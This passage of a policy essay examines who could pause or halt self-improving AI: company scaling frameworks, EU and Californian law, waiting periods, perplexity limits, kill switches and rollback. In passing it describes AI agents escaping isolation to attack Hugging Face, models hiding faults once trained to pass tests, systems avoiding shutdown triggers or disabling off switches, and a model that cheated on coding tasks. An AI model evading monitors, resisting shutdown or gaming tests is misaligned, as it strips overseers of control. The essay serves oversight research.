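The decision prevented a public release, but a shelved model could still write code or training data for its successor unless the company also restricts its internal use. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If developers respond to a failed test by training until a model passes, they may fix the fault, or they may produce a model that hides it better. To tell which had happened, supervisors would need tests that the developers had not used in training.

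A safeguard can also fail without causing any incident. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, which automatically screen how a model is used, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company then concluded that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons had been higher than it previously assessed. The public learned of the gap only because Anthropic found it and chose to report it.

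### What selected figures and single cases can establish

The Hugging Face breach showed that agents can escape a company's attempt to isolate them, so no company can assume that its own agents will stay isolated. A safety plan that depends on isolation needs evidence from that company's own systems. The breach is little evidence of how often such escapes occur, because nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without one.

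Outsiders cannot rank companies by the number of incidents they publish. Suppose one company has ten serious incidents in a year and publishes eight, while another has twenty and publishes two. The first would look four times as dangerous, even though it had half as many incidents. If regulators or customers judged the companies by these published counts, both companies would have a reason to publish less.

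Figures that embarrass a company are more believable than flattering ones because the company had a reason to leave them out. Anthropic gained little by revealing that safety received 6 per cent of its research compute for a week, or that a classifier had a gap for eleven months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, came to value such reports after initial scepticism, but on the assumption that the company was not leaving out the worst. A company could also disclose several small failures so that readers would more readily believe there were no large ones.

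Redactions make it harder to weigh METR's conclusion that the pace has roughly doubled. A reader could defend almost any speedup between 1.1 and 2.9 from the public figures, so those figures alone are not enough to support the conclusion. Readers have to treat it as a competent opinion based on evidence they have not seen. That is better than no opinion, but a second one from a reviewer with access to the same evidence would help.

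Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, which would make false figures harder to publish. The plan would help more if the company also committed in advance to which figures it would release each month, so that it could not drop one when the result was bad, as it dropped METR's check of the compute split. The most useful addition would be the share of planted misbehaviour that its monitors catch, because the number of blocked actions means little without that share.

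Even perfectly accurate figures would cover only systems that people can still investigate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left transcripts in which they discussed what they were doing, and three people with AI help could reconstruct much of it within a week. Supervisors do not yet have such a record for a system that knows how investigators work and has a reason to leave no evidence.

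## Commitments, laws and proposals on who may pause or stop

To halt a self-improving system, someone needs the authority to order the halt, evidence that arrives in time, and the means to carry out the order. While the system is used only inside the company that developed it, that company holds almost all of these. Company rules, proposals to slow AI development, and current laws differ mainly in how much authority, evidence and control they would give to anyone else.

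### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The July version sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's models cross it if they can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of AI, and the trend is likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined yearly gain would rise from ninefold to 81-fold.

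METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed this line by July. That month, Anthropic also clarified that the second test excludes AI that only keeps progress steady as other sources of progress run out. AI might therefore not cross the threshold until it had fully replaced human researchers, even if it was already doing most of the research and people had lost track of the work.

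Crossing the automated-research threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy in February that dropped this commitment. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's remaining unilateral promise at this threshold is to pursue goals from a public roadmap. One goal is to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for sabotage by people or AI. Under the policy, these goals "are not hard commitments".

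Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but these promises depend on its competitors. The table shows what it would do if it had, or was about to have, a model past the threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
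| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No promised delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

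The situation in the last row most worries supporters of a pause, and it is the one where the policy leaves the company free to continue.

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are just as risky, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Staff can report violations anonymously. At least 200 employees see the full risk report and so would have the information to object, but only a few people could order a halt.

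The timetable is slow for a self-improving system. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. A system with the 11.8-day development cycle in the earlier example could finish two successors in that time. Outside reviewers get another 30 days, and the policy does not yet require them to finish before the company decides. They also depend on what the company shows them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including its internal tests and its monitoring for acceleration.

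### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to a rule for stopping. AI reaches the framework's "critical" level of self-improvement when either a model is a superhuman research scientist, or AI has produced a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

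The second test has a built-in delay. OpenAI's example of a fifth of the time is four weeks, so after three months of confirming the trend, the company would already have three new generations of models. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more careful than the rival.

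The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one capability level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can do, at a similar cost, the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before large-scale internal use as well as before public release. Making the case before internal use is the right timing, but the company judges its own case.

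In 2024, at a summit in Seoul, all three companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. They can also change those thresholds. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, most with modest changes. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that changes this quickly, but it makes a written threshold a poor guide to what the company will do when a model reaches it.

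### The plan to let AI do the research

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper argues that the companies intend to reduce human oversight. She describes a near future in which hundreds of thousands of AI agents do the research and write reports faster than people can read them. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

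Piper's main objection is that human attention is too scarce. Anthropic's figures support her, since its staff read about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag each week. But people can keep the power to stop a system without reading everything. They could let agents run the experiments and still decide for themselves whether each successor may start work. Piper's argument is strongest against this safeguard, because the people deciding would rely on a summary written by the AI they were judging.

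Both companies acknowledge risks but give several reasons for going ahead. OpenAI, quoted by Piper, believes that automated research will produce models that "directly enhance human welfare". Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026) expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and fears that authoritarian governments will build powerful AI if democracies do not. The companies also hope that AI will speed up alignment research enough for it to keep pace with everything else. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026) calls these plans nebulous and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence.

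Handing alignment research to an AI creates a problem for supervisors beyond the general problems with the handover argument. An AI that designs the safety tests also produces the evidence that people would use to decide whether to halt it or its successor. By contrast, when an AI helps train a faster model, people can check the result by timing it. A company could reduce the problem by keeping some tests that no AI had helped to write.

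### Waiting between one model and the next

In September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. He worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to employees', companies in democracies would agree on limits with their governments' help, and those governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, but that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to show the faults researchers now need to study.

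Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* calls using AI to design better AI the biggest question in this debate. Amodei (2026) addressed it in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block internal use as well as public release. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The other two principles are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

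The speed limit could be a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would not be allowed to use it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), it also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

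Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Postponing one large training run by six weeks would cause a delay of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges and come from the AI Futures Project's own model, which has been wrong in both directions before.

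Although these delays sound disappointing, a waiting period also gives people a fixed time to examine each model before it can influence the next. Ninety days may not be enough. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report appeared 113 days after the date it covered, so a review at that pace would have ended after the longest initial wait. The rule would also need a firm definition of "significantly greater capabilities", or a company could release many small improvements that never triggered it. If nobody can extend the wait after a bad result, the model will still start work on schedule.

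### Limits that depend on how well people can monitor

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another kind of limit, based on how well models predict text. Developers would agree on the limit and commit not to cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing between two equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, and lower is better. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70; Davidmanheim (2026) quotes this central passage in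 *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

This has an advantage over a fixed delay because development resumes when supervisors are better at their job. Models might also reach the first limit soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Models would have taken nearly 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window at the old rate, but would take under seven weeks at the new one, which is very little time to invent a new way of monitoring them.

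In December, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea but raised three objections to relying on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o had about the same loss as o3 but scored 127.

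Kaplan's second objection is that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of misalignment may be greater. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. MacDiarmid's experiments also support Kaplan's concern, because a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became more broadly misaligned. Kaplan would therefore also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

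Davidmanheim adds that companies divide text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 60. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 0.60 and 0.75, and a rule against going below 0.70 would stop only the first. Measuring loss per character would correct this. The companies would still need to test their models on the same text, but OpenAI's published figures measure loss on its own code, which it is unlikely to share with its rivals.

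All three of Kaplan's objections concern the measure, and better measures could answer them. It would be harder to agree on who decides that the monitoring milestone has been reached. Developers waiting to resume work would have a strong incentive to judge a new monitor good enough. An outside body could instead plant examples of misbehaviour and require the monitor to catch a set percentage of them.

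### Pausing alone and checking on others

Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. A company's lead limits how long it can pause without falling behind. If it is six months ahead and pauses for twelve, a less careful rival would lead for the last six.

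But every company can reason this way, so all may continue even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. The argument also assumes that the company that continues is more careful than the others, and each company is inclined to believe this of itself. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to lead the industry towards safer practices also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

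Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to keep the lead. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, but if a year or two is enough, the American lead might provide most of that time.

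Some observers question whether the companies mean what they say. Scientific American reported that Anthropic planned to bring governments, researchers and rivals together to see whether a coordinated slowdown could work. It also reported that sceptics read such warnings as a business strategy. A company could be sincere and still benefit from rules that slowed its competitors. Outsiders can test its sincerity by whether it accepts limits that it could not later remove on its own.

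A joint slowdown also needs verification. Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing a very large training run because it uses so many chips and so much electricity. Better training methods leave no such trace, nor does secretly letting a new model help with research during the waiting period. With 30,000 agents working on one platform, even the company might struggle to tell which of them had contributed to the next model.

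That is why Amodei would start by placing evaluators inside the companies, like the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power each company uses for AI research, which at least gives evaluators a quantity to measure. They would still have to distinguish research from other uses, and Anthropic dropped the only outside check of its own compute figures before METR had reached a conclusion. Evaluators who can only write a report would also lack the authority to act on what they find, whereas a bank supervisor can call on a regulator with legal powers.

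### What the law reaches

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

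The duties include both of Sterz's conditions, causal power and epistemic access. Read strictly, they would prevent companies from using a superintelligence for any high-risk purpose, because nobody could properly understand its abilities. But they apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", so one could argue that a stop button and some training are enough.

The Act classifies most systems by what they are for, such as administering justice or deciding who gets into a university, and its list of uses does not include designing AI models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and finds the Act's oversight duties ill-suited to systems built to work without people. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending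 on the type of system. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, AI will probably have automated AI research before either date.

The EU AI Act largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. It exempts research and development done before a product goes on the market, and its rules for general-purpose models apply mainly to models offered in the EU. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model covered by those rules, which gives it real power over release. But the developer could still use a withdrawn model outside the EU to work on its successor.

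California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades their oversight, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But it gives no state official the power to halt a model, and the highest fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. According to Lawfare, the main duties in both laws apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. SB 53 also defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, so it could miss a dangerous successor trained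 with much less.

Internal models matter because a developer may never release the model most capable of doing research. According to Mowshowitz, an unreleased model scored 62.8 per cent on an Anthropic test of how well models could replace the company's own researchers, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. A law that applied only at release would not have covered the unreleased model.

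Amodei's proposal would close this gap by letting the government block internal training and use. Lifland points out that contested judgements would be unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still poor, but he would rather trust the government with them than the companies. Stanton reports that Democrats plan to make AI a priority when they take control of Congress in January 2027, though the president could veto a bill. Speed is another difficulty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. The model should stay switched off while an agency hears both sides, even if that takes a month.

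Liability can fill some of the gaps, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to be careful. Amodei wants to keep it alongside regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability alone is not enough. Lawsuits deter the worst outcomes least, because a company cannot pay damages greater than everything it owns.

### Stopping a system that is already at work

After release, the company loses its near-monopoly on the means of stopping a system. A kill switch is still useful, but its designers must decide in advance what would justify pressing it. They can foresee triggers such as runaway spending, a sudden rise in the number of copies or traffic to an unknown network, but not the signs of a plan that no person would have thought of. A system that understood the triggers could also avoid setting them off, and the off-switch game shows that it may have little reason to leave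 the switch working.

One remedy is to make stopping the default. Train drivers hold down a device called a dead man's handle, and the train brakes if they let go. Similarly, each copy of a model could need a new digital permit every day and stop unless people chose to renew it. Supervisors could then stop it because they lacked good reasons to continue, even if nothing in particular had alarmed them. But they could easily start renewing permits as automatically as users approve a coding agent's requests.

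Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, works when the earlier version was safe and the new one has done nothing permanent. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. It began to withdraw the update three days later, and restoring the previous model solved the problem. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and many needed repair by hand.

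With a self-improving system, people would also have to know how far back to go. Suppose they find a fault in the ninth model that first arose in the fifth. Returning to the eighth would not remove the fault, and returning to the fourth would work only if the company had kept it and could tell where the fault began. If it could not tell, the only safe choice might be the last model that people had built themselves, which might be unable to operate software that later models had rewritten.

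Neither a recall nor a daily permit affects a copy of a model run by someone outside the developer's control. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and enough computers can run it and remove the check. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public file-sharing network about a week after the company began offering them to approved researchers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, but only the copies under their control.

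Economic dependence on an AI system can deter supervisors from shutting it down, even when the off switch works. Suppose that a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a shutdown would cost $1 billion. Stopping the system is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 0.1 per cent. Once hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the system, a shutdown might cost $100 billion, and the probability would have to exceed 10 per cent. Supervisors would then reject a warning they would have acted on a few years earlier. Users' attachment to a chatbot can also make it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored the model for paying customers within days.

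Dependence grows gradually, so people can limit it if they start early. They could keep older systems working, require essential services to show that they can run for a week without the AI, and regularly switch it off as a drill. These precautions cost money every year and seem wasteful until someone needs them. A company would also find it easier to promise them to customers at the outset than to impose them later.

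### What has to be ready before first deployment

Some forms of supervision, such as audits, incident reports and liability rules, can be improved while a system is in operation. Others do little good unless they are in place before the system is first used internally.

| Measure | Why it cannot wait |
|---|---|
| A tested way to stop every copy, including work on a successor | The system could spread or finish a successor while people are still building the switch |
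| Named people who may halt it without asking permission | A dispute about authority could last longer than a development cycle |
| Strong protection for the weights | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| A saved earlier model, and proof that the company can run on it | Later changes may make the earlier model unusable |
| Logs that the system cannot edit | Investigators cannot recover evidence that it has erased |
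| A rule that no successor starts work before people approve it | The next cycle could begin before anyone has examined the last one |

More people should be able to halt a system than to restart it. In Toyota's factories, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody resolves the problem in time. An AI company could let any senior engineer, embedded evaluator or regulator stop a system at once, and require several of them to agree before it resumed. The company would have to accept some false alarms, but if each one delayed research by a day, many would be worth accepting for each real emergency caught.

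None of the company frameworks, laws or proposals described here requires all six measures. Anthropic's policy nearly requires the logging measure, and Amodei's waiting period would partly provide the last one. A drill can test most of the others with little effort while the system is still weak. The company would issue a stop order without warning, count the copies still running an hour later, and then try to work for a week with the previous model.
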